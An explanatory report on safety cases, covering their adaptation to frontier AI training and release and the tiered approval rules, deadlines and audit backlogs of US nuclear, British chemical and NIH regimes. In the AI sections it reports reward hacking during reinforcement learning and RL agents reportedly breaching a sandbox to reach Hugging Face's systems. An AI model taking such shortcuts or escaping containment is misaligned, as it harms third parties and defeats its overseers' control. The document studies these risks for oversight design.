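# Safety cases for AI training and deployment: how deep, when, and with what backlog

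## What a safety case is, and the questions of depth, timing and backlog

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Operators in hazardous industries write one before a major decision, such as whether to build a plant or put a system into service, for the regulator or senior manager who will decide. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Since 2024, researchers have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2026, OpenAI began introducing safety cases for training as well as for release.

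Safety cases grew out of dissatisfaction with design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that safety assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to mean building equipment to a prescribed design. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because an operator could follow every rule without examining the safety of the whole system. A safety case instead requires the operator to explain why the system is safe to a reader who starts by assuming it is unsafe.

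### Claim, argument and evidence

Buhl and colleagues define a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough" for a given setting. It has three parts. The claim states what is safe and under which conditions. The evidence is what the author has measured, inspected or calculated. The argument explains why that evidence is good enough to support the claim.

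A parent who has built a treehouse claims that it is safe enough for two children under ten in dry weather. Her evidence is a load test (200 kg of sandbags lay on the platform for a day and nothing cracked), a tree surgeon's note that the trunk is sound, and the height of the railing, which comes up to the children's shoulders. She argues that two children under ten weigh less than 100 kg together, so the platform has already carried twice the load it will have to carry, on a trunk that can bear it, and that neither child can topple over the rail. A neighbour who reads this objects that children jump, and that a landing child briefly loads the boards with several times its own weight, so a factor of two may be too little. The neighbour could find this gap without touching the treehouse because the parent had written down why she thought the sandbags were enough.

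A test report on the same treehouse would only say that it held 200 kg of sandbags for one day without cracking. The reader would have to work out whether that is sufficient for two jumping children. A checklist can miss a hazard entirely. If nobody put the trunk on the list, the builder can correctly tick off galvanised bolts, a fixed ladder and a railing even though the trunk is rotten.

AI developers already publish something similar, the system card, which reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. A system card can contain all the evidence a safety case needs, and sometimes much of the argument, but it need not claim that the evidence shows the model is safe enough. It also usually comes out with the model, which is too late to inform a decision about training. A company's safety framework is a standing policy for all its frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system.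 Buhl and colleagues add that a safety case can't simply show that the developer followed its framework. It also has to justify the framework by explaining why a model below the company's thresholds is safe enough to release.

They sketch a possible AI version, which they warn is only an illustration. The claim is that a chatbot open to the public does not pose an unacceptable risk. They define an unacceptable risk as a probability of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it does not cross a series of capability "red lines". The evidence includes test results, expert consultation on where the red lines belong, and reports by outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). No test of a chatbot directly measures a probability of one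 in ten million, so the safety case depends almost entirely on the argument that connects the test results to that number.

This is also the part that authors most easily skip. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, point to a published AI example in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Their field uses the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what the author already believed.

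### The stages of a model's life

An AI safety case needs different arguments at different times, because what the model is doing changes a lot between the first day of training and public release.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and it takes no actions. Next comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rewards it for good results, and training adjusts it to earn more reward. Many of these tasks now require the model to write and run code or use other software tools, so it acts on real computers. It normally does this inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions from reaching anything else. In internal deployment, the company's own staff and systems use the model for practical work. In external deployment, customers or the public get access. A model can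 go back and forth between these stages, since a company may give staff an early version while training continues.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups the training stages as "research" and describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external use. During training, the company is least sure of the model's alignment (whether the model reliably acts as its developers intend), so it relies on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system matter more. A safety case for a training run is therefore mostly an argument about containment, while a case for public release must also address what millions of people might do with the model.

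A model nobody outside the company can use could still hurt people, because RL gives it both the means to act and an incentive to find shortcuts. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the result, reward hacking, in which a model completes a task in a risky or unintended way because that earns a higher score. If the sandbox has a flaw, a model taking such a shortcut can reach other people's computers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and that OpenAI later paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

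### Depth

The amount of analysis a safety case needs depends on the hazard. A treehouse needs a page at most, while a reactor needs far more. Hazardous industries commonly sort activities into hazard categories that determine which documents each one needs. Too little analysis misses flaws such as a rotten trunk under the treehouse, but too much takes up the time of the few people who understand the system and can make the one weak step in the argument hard to find among hundreds of pages about strong ones.

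AI companies grade models mainly by capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous ability. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. So the grade affects when safeguards are due as well as how strong they must be.

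Grading only works if people can measure the hazard, which is hard for AI. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders propose basing shared thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so two companies could plausibly place equally dangerous models in different grades.

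### Timing

A developer can finish its safety case before an activity begins, at the start, or afterwards. Published work on AI has mostly dealt with the decision to deploy, and Feakins and colleagues consider this focus a serious mistake. In safety engineering, engineers start the case when development begins and update it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its design, and that evidence that it didn't crash in testing is only one part of the argument. A developer who starts the case after training can report that the tests found nothing alarming, but can no longer change how the model was built.

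Writing a safety case early is difficult, however, because the model it covers does not exist before the training run, and some of the most useful evidence appears only once the activity is under way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour that the company's earlier tests had missed and that came to light when staff began using an unreleased model. An early case therefore has to rest heavily on containment and on predictions about the model, and somebody has to revise it as results come in.

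One way to handle this is a hold point, a stage that work may not pass until a named person or body agrees. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) takes roughly this approach to RL. The company believes structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run continues. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so this documentation may fall well short of what a nuclear regulator would expect.

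The claim can also leave room for change. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, plus some further training. The developer may keep improving the model within that buffer but must prepare a new safety case once the model exceeds it. This is an early AI version of approved limits, the conditions within which an operator may make changes without seeking approval again. Wide limits avoid many reviews, but the original argument then has to cover systems that nobody has tested.

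### Backlog

Someone has to review every revision of a safety case. Suppose reviewers receive four safety cases a month and finish three. After a year, twelve are waiting, and the next to arrive will wait about four months even if nothing else goes wrong. Somebody has to decide what happens to the activity during that wait. It can stop, which is expensive. It can continue under an out-of-date safety case, or under an interim justification, which is a temporary document that lets work go on while the operator fixes a known gap in the analysis. The reviewers can also read faster, but their reviews would get worse, and nobody looking at the queue from outside would notice.

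An activity's approval lag is the time it runs without a current, approved safety document. A lag of four months may be tolerable for a plant that changes little over decades. For AI, it could span several generations of models. The blogger thezvi points out in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after launching its predecessor. Buhl and colleagues write that developers and governments still have to build the capacity to review safety cases.

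### Approval, filing and publication

A rule that requires a safety document can mean three different things. Under approval, the activity must wait until someone with the power to refuse it has agreed. Under filing, the operator gives the document to an authority, which may or may not review it, while the activity goes ahead. Under publication, the operator makes the document public.

AI rules often require companies only to file or publish documents. OpenAI (2026), for example, presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as an explanation of how its practices align with emerging legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers externally deployed models and some internal deployments where the concern is that a model might get around oversight. Publishing it is useful because outsiders can compare it with what the company does, but publication doesn't by itself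 delay a training run.

Approval does exist inside AI companies. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that under OpenAI's September guidelines, a colleague looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run, although they all work for the company that wants it to happen. thezvi would also give the board and technical staff a veto, so that the power is not limited to one level of management.

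An outside evaluator has the power to approve a model only if the company has to wait for its agreement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, will get access to unreleased models and training data, with public reports to follow. This access may well help them find problems the company has missed, but it does not by itself give them that power. The proposal that InfoCom describes leaves open whether companies would have to wait for anyone's agreement. They would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a capability threshold, but OpenAI does not settle who would enforce this or what governments would do.

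The distinction also matters for backlogs. Where a company only has to file or publish a document, it can proceed before anyone reads it, so unread documents can accumulate without delaying projects.

### What different records can show

Written rules are the easiest evidence to find, and they show what the rule-makers intended. But a rule requiring approval before start-up doesn't prove that operators waited for it. Audits and regulators' records show what happened at the sites the auditors visited, including how late the documents were. Accident inquiries examine causes in more depth, and can establish whether a safety case missed the hazard or managers ignored a good safety case. Because inquiries follow failures, they provide little evidence about accidents that safety cases may have prevented. This is partly why, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, there is little empirical evidence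 that safety cases work, even though most practitioners consider them effective.

Published AI safety cases show only what developers can write with present methods and how well it holds up when outsiders read it. Companies choose which cases to publish, so the published ones may be better than the rest.

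## Written rules in hazardous industries: how documents are graded by hazard

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns nuclear sites where people do research, testing and production, and also disassemble nuclear materials and prepare them for transport. Contractors run many of these sites and write the safety documents, which the department approves. The department is therefore both the customer for the work and the body that can forbid it. A separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), regulates commercial power reactors.

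The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020) gives the revised text of the governing rule, Part 830 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Subpart B requires a "safety basis", which serves roughly the same purpose as a safety case, for each facility above a certain level of hazard. The safety basis combines a documented safety analysis, which shows how far the contractor can operate the facility safely, with the hazard controls that this conclusion depends on. Some of those controls are binding operating limits, which the department calls technical safety requirements.

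### Three categories and an exemption

The Department of Energy's *Hazard Categorization of DOE Nuclear Facilities* (2018) sorts facilities by how far serious harm could reach. An accident at a Category 1 facility could have significant consequences outside the site. The consequences at a Category 2 facility could spread across the site, and those at a Category 3 facility would stay close to the work.

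In practice, Category 1 covers reactors that can produce at least 20 megawatts of heat, and any other facility that a senior DOE official designates. Category 2 covers smaller reactors, facilities that hold radioactive material above a set threshold, and facilities where material could accidentally start a nuclear chain reaction. Category 3 covers facilities with amounts between that threshold and a lower one.

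Below that threshold, Subpart B does not apply, so the contractor does not need a documented safety analysis or technical safety requirements, although the quality assurance requirements in Part 830 still apply. The standard recommends administrative controls to keep the facility below the threshold. Contractors still have reason to document hazards, since a building with very little radioactivity can hold a lethal quantity of chemicals. EFCOG, an association of DOE contractors, describes a practice of making the hazard analysis for such facilities more rigorous as the possible non-nuclear consequences grow.

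### Sorting a facility by arithmetic

Each radioactive material has two threshold quantities. The Category 3 threshold is the amount that, if it escaped, would give a person 30 metres away a dose of 10 rem, twice the normal US annual limit for a radiation worker. The Category 2 threshold is the amount that would give a person just under 300 metres away a dose of 1 rem.

Most facilities hold several materials, so the contractor divides each inventory by its threshold and adds the fractions:

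Sum of ratios = Q₁/T₁ + Q₂/T₂ + … + Qₙ/Tₙ

Here Q is the quantity held and T is the threshold for that material. If the sum is 1 or more, the facility falls in the category whose thresholds the contractor used.

An imaginary laboratory holds 30 curies of caesium-137, 10 of strontium-90 and 50 of cobalt-60. A curie is a unit of radioactivity. The thresholds below come from the 2018 edition of the standard, DOE-STD-1027-2018, with its January 2019 change notice.

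| Material | Curies held | Category 3 threshold | Fraction | Category 2 threshold | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium-137 | 30 | 61.9 | 0.485 | 20,800 | 0.0014 |
| Strontium-90 | 10 | 26.5 | 0.377 | 50,700 | 0.0002 |
| Cobalt-60 | 50 | 290 | 0.172 | 258,000 | 0.0002 |
| **Sum** | | | **1.03** | | **0.0018** |

The laboratory is a Category 3 facility, although none of its three materials would have put it there alone, since each is below half its threshold. It is also far below Category 2. Category 3 covers a wide range, and a facility with only caesium stays in it from 61.9 curies up to 20,800.

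A contractor can legitimately avoid writing a safety analysis in several ways. If the laboratory removes 2 curies of strontium, the sum drops to 0.96 and Subpart B no longer applies. If the cobalt is in sealed capsules that have passed specified tests, such as those for heat and impact, the contractor may leave it out of the sum, which then comes to 0.86. The contractor must keep records showing that each capsule still meets its test standard. Splitting the inventory between two buildings can also work, provided that they share no ventilation system or process piping and that a fire in one can't bring down the other. The standard requires the contractor to count the maximum inventory, so it can't avoid the analysis by counting when stocks are low.

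This first pass is deliberately crude so that a manager can do it quickly. A more careful hazard analysis can then change the thresholds. In the standard's example, the Category 3 threshold for phosphorus-32 is about 12 curies, based on the assumption that half the material would escape. If the phosphorus is in a less volatile form, such as a watery solution, the contractor may be able to justify assuming that only 1 per cent would escape, which raises the threshold fiftyfold to 600 curies (unless direct radiation from the material sets a lower one). A Category 3 facility can also move up to a higher hazard category if its material escapes more easily than the standard assumes.

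Safety equipment can't lower the category. The contractor has to analyse each accident as though the sprinklers and filters were absent, and may count only the amount, form and location of the material and the energy available to spread it. This seems right, because if a good filter could exempt a facility from the rule, nobody would have to analyse whether the filter is good. The department also has to approve any downgrade to below Category 3.

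Part 830 still requires categorisation consistent with the 1992 edition, as revised in 1997. In 2018 the department proposed adding "or successor document" to that requirement, then dropped the words after commenters objected that they would let the department change the method without public comment. According to its own text, the 2018 edition is an acceptable way to comply with the rule. But its Category 3 thresholds are higher for many materials, so the edition a contractor uses can determine whether a facility needs a safety analysis.

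### How much each tier must write

For a facility in any of the three categories, the contractor must define the work, identify and analyse its hazards, assign the category, write a documented safety analysis, and set the controls, but the depth of the analysis varies. Part 830 calls this the graded approach, and the relevant factors it lists include the size of the hazard, the stage of the facility's life and the facility's particular characteristics. The contractor must record how it graded the analysis and send that record to the department.

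The imaginary laboratory may use a simplified method reserved for Category 3 facilities other than reactors. The analysis must include a basic description of the facility and its work, a qualitative assessment of the hazards, and the controls with the reasons for them. The Department of Energy expects those controls to consist mainly of inventory limits and general safety programmes such as training and fire protection. A few people who know the laboratory could do much of the hazard analysis with the "what-if" technique. They would ask what would happen if, for example, someone dropped the caesium container or the waste bin next to it caught fire, then describe in words how bad each outcome would be and what prevents it. The most important control might be a one-line rule against bringing in more than 30 curies of caesium.

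A plant that dissolves radioactive material in acid needs far more. The contractor has to identify natural and man-made hazards systematically, then evaluate normal operation, abnormal conditions and accidents, including events that start outside the plant. It has to consider whether to analyse accidents worse than those the plant was designed to withstand. It must also derive each control from this analysis and show that the control is adequate. For chemical processing, the 2018 standard suggests methods such as a hazard and operability study, in which a team works through the process and asks what would happen if a flow, temperature or pressure differed from its intended value. To estimate a release, the contractor then needs figures for how much material the accident could disturb, what share would become airborne, and what share of that is fine enough to breathe in.

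The appropriate analysis depends on an operation's complexity and the type of facility, as well as the hazard category. The standard accepts the what-if technique for some simple Category 2 operations, such as packaging waste, even though they involve much larger quantities than the laboratory does. A reactor's analysis may follow the format the NRC sets for power plants, while a crew cleaning up contaminated ground with no permanent structure may base its analysis partly on ordinary hazardous-waste safety plans.

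Part 830 forbids grading in how a facility carries out its technical safety requirements and in the process it uses to decide whether a change needs approval. A small facility may write a less detailed analysis, but it must keep to its limits as strictly as a reactor does.

### When the documents are due

For a new facility in any of the three categories, the contractor must first write a preliminary documented safety analysis, which sets out the safety criteria for the design, the features needed to meet them, and an initial list of safety programmes. The department must approve it before the contractor buys materials or components or starts to build. Part of the stated purpose is to avoid paying for a plant that the department will later reject.

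As an exception, the department may authorise limited procurement and construction without an approved preliminary analysis if it finds that this would not harm public health and safety and is in the department's best interests. The second condition is easy to meet, because an owner with a late project can nearly always see an interest in starting early. Cleanup, decommissioning and other work without significant construction generally needs no preliminary analysis.

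The next deadline is start-up, because the contractor may not begin operating until the department has issued a safety evaluation report. In it, the department's reviewers explain whether the analysis is sufficient, how far the contractor has met the rule, and why the department approves, with any conditions. Readers can then examine the department's reasoning as well as the contractor's.

Part 830 sets no deadline for the department to finish that review. A contractor may regard its quality assurance programme as approved if 90 days pass without an answer, but a safety basis is never approved by default, so a slow reviewer can delay a new facility indefinitely.

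At an existing facility, a slow review delays only the proposed change. While the department considers an updated safety basis, the contractor must keep operating under the old approved one, within its limits. This is a sensible way to handle a backlog as long as the old analysis is still sound, but it works much less well when the update was prompted by a mistake in that analysis.

Every year the contractor sends the department either its current analysis or a letter stating that nothing has changed. Until 2020 the department had to approve this annual update. The revised rule removed that requirement despite commenters' objections, and the department now concentrates on approving individual changes before they happen. How well sites met these deadlines has to be checked in the audit records.

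### The unreviewed safety question

Facilities change too often for the department to approve every change, so the contractor applies a test to decide which ones go to the department. The contractor uses it before altering the facility or a procedure described in the safety analysis, and before running a test or experiment that the analysis does not describe. The test also applies when someone suspects that the analysis is inadequate.

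The contractor then looks for any of three conditions:

1. The change could make an accident or equipment failure that the analysis already covers more likely, or make its consequences worse.
2. The change could create the possibility of a different type of accident or failure.
3. The analysis may not cover the worst case, or may be inadequate in some other way.

If any of these holds, the situation is an unreviewed safety question, and the contractor needs DOE approval before acting. If none holds, the contractor may go ahead and lists the decision in a yearly summary.

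Suppose the laboratory's approved analysis treats a dropped container as its worst accident and assumes that nobody keeps flammable liquids in the room. Staff can replace a workbench described in the analysis with another of the same size and material, because this affects neither the chance of a drop nor its consequences. If they also want to keep a drum of solvent beside the new bench, the laboratory has to ask first, because a solvent fire could spread caesium in a way that the analysis never considered. The drum falls outside the laboratory's approved limits even though the amount of caesium hasn't changed and the laboratory is still in Category 3.

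The wording of the test is strict, since a change fails if it merely *could* raise the likelihood or consequences of an accident. But the contractor applies the test to its own changes. The department approves the contractor's procedure in advance and sees a summary afterwards, but when a change passes, the department doesn't check that result before the change is made. A contractor who wants to avoid delay has an incentive to find that nothing needs approval. Twenty changes that each pass the test might also undermine the analysis together. Commenters raised this in 2018, and the department replied that it would look at the benefit of more guidance.

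The 2020 revision narrowed the test so that contractors no longer had to consider whether a change reduced the "margin of safety". The Department of Energy said this criterion was vague and had never caught a change that the other criteria missed. Commenters pointed out that the NRC had added new criteria when it dropped the same phrase. The department answered that the NRC uses those additions for large reactors and not for other nuclear facilities. That is a fair reply for the laboratory but a weaker one for the reactors that the department also oversees.

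A suspected flaw in the analysis sets off a more urgent procedure. The contractor puts the facility in a safe condition, notifies the department, applies the test and reports the result promptly. It can't lift the restrictions until it has sent the department a safety evaluation of the situation. If the flaw is an unreviewed safety question, the contractor can request a "justification for continued operations", DOE's form of interim justification. This is a temporary change to the safety basis that the department must review and approve. It lets the facility keep running with the department's knowledge, but it also reduces the pressure to repair the analysis quickly.

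### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The parts of the rule described here appear to remain in force despite the recent push to build reactors faster. On 6 August 2026, the Department of Energy's regulations still applied the safety basis requirements to Categories 1, 2 and 3 and exempted everything below Category 3.

Most of the activity has been in related rules. The Department of Energy's *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2026) proposes changes to Part 851, which protects workers from injury and illness. Nuclear News' *DOE looks to streamline worker safety and health regs* (2026) links the proposal to the department's Reactor Pilot Program and to a May 2025 executive order on reactor testing. According to AIHA (2026), a professional association for workplace health, the proposal would remove several requirements and add a section for contractors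 working under the Office of Nuclear Energy. None of this directly changes the safety basis, but it shows the direction of policy.

A separate proposal could give DOE's approvals more weight outside its own sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* (2026) covers designs already authorised by the department or the military. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026) says another executive order directs the NRC to create a faster route for such designs once they have "demonstrated the ability to function safely". A second regulator can save a lot of time by relying on the first one's work, but it may also inherit the first one's mistakes. The seriousness of that risk depends on how much the NRC would still check for itself.

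### Chemical plants, British reactors and gene laboratories

The European Union's Seveso III Directive of 2012 and the regulations that implement it in Britain, the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 2015, assign chemical sites to tiers using the same kind of arithmetic as DOE, but with tonnes instead of curies. The lower tier starts at 10 tonnes for chlorine and 50 for ammonia, and the upper tier starts at 25 and 200. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 30 of ammonia scores 6/10 + 30/50 = 1.2 against the lower thresholds and 6/25 + 30/200 = 0.39 against the upper ones. It belongs in the lower tier because only the first sum reaches 1.

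A lower-tier operator notifies the authorities and writes a major accident prevention policy. An upper-tier operator must also submit a full safety report and review it at least every five years. The authority examines the report and sends back its conclusions. It doesn't formally approve the report, but it must prohibit operation if the operator's safety measures are seriously deficient. In Britain, the operator of a new upper-tier site must wait for those conclusions before starting construction, and again before starting operation. An existing site keeps running while the authority examines its revised report. Britain's offshore oil regime, which followed the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, is stricter because an installation may not operate until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

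In Britain, the company that holds a nuclear site licence develops the safety case over the life of the plant. It typically produces a preliminary safety report, then further reports before construction, before commissioning (the first testing of the installed plant) and before routine operation, each drawing on more evidence than the last. The licence conditions require the company to divide the work into stages where appropriate, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation can require its consent before the company moves from one stage to the next. These hold points might come before workers pour the first concrete for the reactor building or before they load the fuel. The regulator chooses which hold points to control itself and leaves the rest to the company's procedures.

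Changes to a running plant follow a similar pattern. The company must classify each modification by its safety significance, usually by how bad the result would be if it were badly designed or carried out. The most significant modifications go to the company's nuclear safety committee and often to the regulator, while people inside the company sign off the minor ones. British sites can have several levels of review, unlike DOE's yes-or-no test. Classifying changes this way should let the regulator spend its time on the ones that matter most, if the company does it honestly.

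The NIH Guidelines, issued by the US National Institutes of Health, cover experiments with recombinant and synthetic DNA at institutions that receive NIH funding for such work. They are especially useful here because their tiers differ mainly in when review must happen. A few experiments, such as cloning the genes for some of the most potent toxins, need approval from both NIH and the institution's own biosafety committee before they begin. Many more, including much of the work with organisms that cause human disease, need only the committee's approval beforehand. For some low-risk experiments, the scientist registers the work with the committee when it starts, and the committee reviews it afterwards. The most routine work is exempt.

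In the group that needs only notice, the committee still learns about each experiment and can intervene, but a low-risk experiment might be over before anyone reads the form. That is reasonable when the worst plausible outcome is minor, and it depends on scientists putting their own experiments in the right group.

| Regime and tier | What sets the tier | Document | Who approves | May work start first? |
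|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOE Categories 1 and 2 | Reactor size, possible chain reaction, or curies against the upper thresholds | Preliminary analysis, then documented safety analysis and operating limits | DOE | No, except limited procurement and construction that DOE authorises |
| DOE Category 3 | Curies against the lower thresholds | The same set, with a simplified and qualitative analysis for non-reactors | DOE | No, with the same exception |
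| DOE below Category 3 | Curies under the lower thresholds | Record of the categorisation | Contractor; DOE for a downgrade | Yes, as far as Subpart B is concerned |
| DOE, change to an existing facility | Unreviewed safety question test | Written determination | Contractor if the test finds no question; DOE if it does | Yes if there is no question; otherwise no |
| Seveso and COMAH, lower tier | Tonnes against the lower thresholds | Notification and accident prevention policy | Nobody | Yes, after notification |
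| Seveso and COMAH, upper tier | Tonnes against the upper thresholds | Safety report | Nobody formally; the authority examines it and can prohibit operation | In Britain, no for a new site; an existing site continues during review |
| British nuclear licensing | Stage of the project, or safety significance of a modification | Staged safety reports, or a case for the modification | The company, and the regulator at the points it specifies | Not past a hold point |
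| NIH Guidelines, approval first | Type of experiment and organism | Registration and review | Biosafety committee; also NIH for a few | No |
| NIH Guidelines, notice at the start | Low-risk experiments outside the other groups | Registration | Biosafety committee, afterwards | Yes |
| NIH Guidelines, exempt | Listed routine work | None | Nobody | Yes |

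## Audits and regulators' records: approval behind operations, and backlogs

Under DOE's rules, contractors may not start up a nuclear facility in Categories 1 to 3 until the department approves its safety basis. But since at least 1981, auditors have been finding facilities without a current, approved safety basis. Most of the evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises the department on its defence sites. The department must respond to the Board's recommendations but may reject them.

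### The audits of the 1980s

The department has required safety documents across its sites since 1976. According to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2008), auditors in 1981 and 1983 found facilities still operating without approved documents. Contractors had finished the drafts four or five years earlier, but the department had not given the reviews enough priority. GAO's 1981 report concluded that the department did not know how safe the design of many of its facilities was.

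GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1986) examined eight existing Department of Energy defence facilities and found that the department had not approved the safety reviews for three of them. A major accident at any of the three could have released significant amounts of radioactive material. Eight facilities are too few to estimate how common unapproved reviews were across the department. The safety criteria in the reviews varied considerably from one facility to another, and some reviews used less thorough methods to look for possible accidents. The department approved the reviews internally, and GAO later told Congress that field offices, which also oversaw the work at the sites, did most of this reviewing.

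GAO recommended that the department promptly complete and approve the reviews for all its high-hazard facilities. GAO lists that recommendation as implemented, with a status note from September 1987.

### Thirty-one of 205 facilities

The backlog returned when the requirements changed. In 2001 the department issued the safety basis requirements now in Part 830 and gave contractors until 10 April 2003 to submit documents that met them. GAO set out to learn how many facilities had complied by the end of 2007.

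The department's database should have had this information, but it was out of date, so GAO made its own list from the records of the department's programme offices, which carry out work such as weapons production and cleanup, and checked it with each site. It then sent an online questionnaire to the 34 officials who oversaw safety at these facilities, and all of them replied between December 2007 and February 2008. The survey covered every facility on the list, so there is no sampling error, but GAO relied on officials to report on their own offices. If they made their offices look better than they were, the true number of late documents was probably higher.

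The survey found 205 high-hazard facilities, and 31 of them, about 15 per cent, had no approved safety basis that met the 2001 requirements. At 21 of the 31, contractors had older documents that they had not updated. At the other ten, contractors were still developing their first safety basis. Since some of the 31 did have a safety analysis, the figure reflects how far the paperwork had fallen behind the rule and doesn't measure how dangerous the facilities were.

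The reasons differed from site to site:

- Idaho National Laboratory had 14 of the late facilities. The department had approved their documents in 2001, but a new contractor and a new programme office took over in 2004 and 2005 and found the underlying analyses inadequate. They did not expect to finish the upgrades until 2012.
- Los Alamos National Laboratory had three. One was a chemistry and metallurgy building operating under a safety basis from 1998. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had warned in 2007 that the building posed significant risks, partly because it lacked a robust structure to contain radioactivity in an accident.
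- Argonne National Laboratory had seven. An official there saw no obvious risks, but several of the facilities held old containers of waste that nobody had characterised and that might burn or explode.

Idaho is the most troubling of these cases for anyone who measures progress by counting approvals. Its facilities had held approved safety documents for several years, and a count in 2002 would presumably have included them among the department's successes. The flaws became known only when people who had neither written nor approved the analyses read them.

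The department replied that the 2001 requirements had allowed for a transition, and that it might be wasteful to upgrade documents for a facility about to close. The second point has some merit, since a new analysis of a building that will be gone in two years protects few people. GAO answered that the deadline had passed five years earlier and that dismantling a facility can increase the risk.

The department's independent oversight office did not know about the 31 facilities. It was the department's only safety office meant to be free of the programme offices' influence. It maintained the database but had decided not to spend money checking the programme offices' entries. Its officials told GAO that neither they nor the programme offices used the database, which existed so that the public could follow the department's progress. They relied on accident reports, periodic inspections and other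 sources, but the office had not inspected eight of the 22 sites with high-hazard facilities in the previous five years.

The department called GAO's draft "fundamentally flawed" and rejected two of its five recommendations: that the oversight office review safety documents for new facilities, and that it keep staff at the sites. GAO softened both. By the end of 2009 the department had rebuilt the database, and GAO eventually marked all five recommendations as implemented. The department then had a better way to count late documents, but that doesn't establish that fewer were late.

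### Interim justifications in practice

GAO gives an example of an interim justification that worked as intended. At Los Alamos, a contractor found an unsafe fire door on a room containing nuclear material. The interim justification addressed the hazard and set a clear end point by requiring staff to empty the room until they had installed a new door.

At the end of 2007, 67 of the 205 facilities had at least one interim justification in force. On average, these were 340 days old and officials expected them to last 930 days in total. One dated from March 2003, and 27 had no expected end date. An interim justification that lasts two and a half years is effectively part of the permanent safety basis, but it may not have had the same scrutiny. In 2007 the Board reviewed several sites' procedures for approving interim justifications and found that none required the rigour it would expect for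 an important change to the safety basis.

The Pantex Plant in Texas, where technicians assemble and take apart nuclear weapons, is an example of one temporary arrangement following another. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Recommendation 2019-01* (2019) draws on a staff review of the hazard analyses for five types of weapon. The staff found adequate controls for the vast majority of accidents, but for some credible ones the documents listed insufficient safety controls or none. Several of these involved a technician tripping and falling against a weapon. The analyses listed a violent reaction of the explosives or a nuclear detonation as possible consequences.

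The Board had raised similar problems in 2010. The contractor produced a plan to fix them by the end of the 2015 financial year, then replaced it in 2013 with a plan for gradual improvement. The 2015 and 2016 editions of the new plan listed a central part of the work as "Ongoing", with no explicit path to completion, and the 2017 edition no longer gave its status.

In June 2018 the contractor asked for an interim justification so that work could continue on weapons whose safety analyses had known flaws. It then withdrew the request and submitted a "safety basis supplement" with similar content, which the department's local office approved that September. The supplement required some useful precautions, such as clearing tripping hazards at the start of a shift, but Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board members objected that it gave the contractor relief before anyone had worked out how far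 the problems extended. The contractor had also missed annual updates, and its procedures allowed three days to correct some departures from the safety basis without stopping work or telling the department.

The danger all this added is hard to gauge. The Board judged the risk unacceptable under the department's own standard, but said that nobody had the data for a numerical estimate. The records show that known flaws remained in the documents for eight years while work went on, and that each new plan made it easier to put off fixing them.

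### How approval falls behind

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Recommendation 2020-01* (2020) describes several ways approval falls behind operations. Contractors and the Department of Energy sometimes postpone correcting a known flaw until the next annual update. Documents go back and forth for several rounds because the two sides disagree or the contractor has submitted weak work. Some sites also have interrelated documents that are hard to update together.

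Suppose the imaginary laboratory with the caesium submits its annual update in January and discovers in February that its sprinklers deliver less water than the analysis assumes. It restricts work in the room and saves the correction for the next January's update. The department returns that update with comments in April, receives a better version in July and approves it in October. The laboratory has then spent 20 months with an analysis known to be wrong, although no step in the review took more than a few months. By then it is already preparing the next update.

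When the department issued the rule in 2001, it predicted that the annual reviews would take "minimal effort" as long as contractors had sought approval for significant changes during the year. According to an internal memorandum from 2017, however, reviews at complex facilities could take several months and still be unfinished when the next year's update arrived. In 2018 the department proposed to stop approving annual updates.

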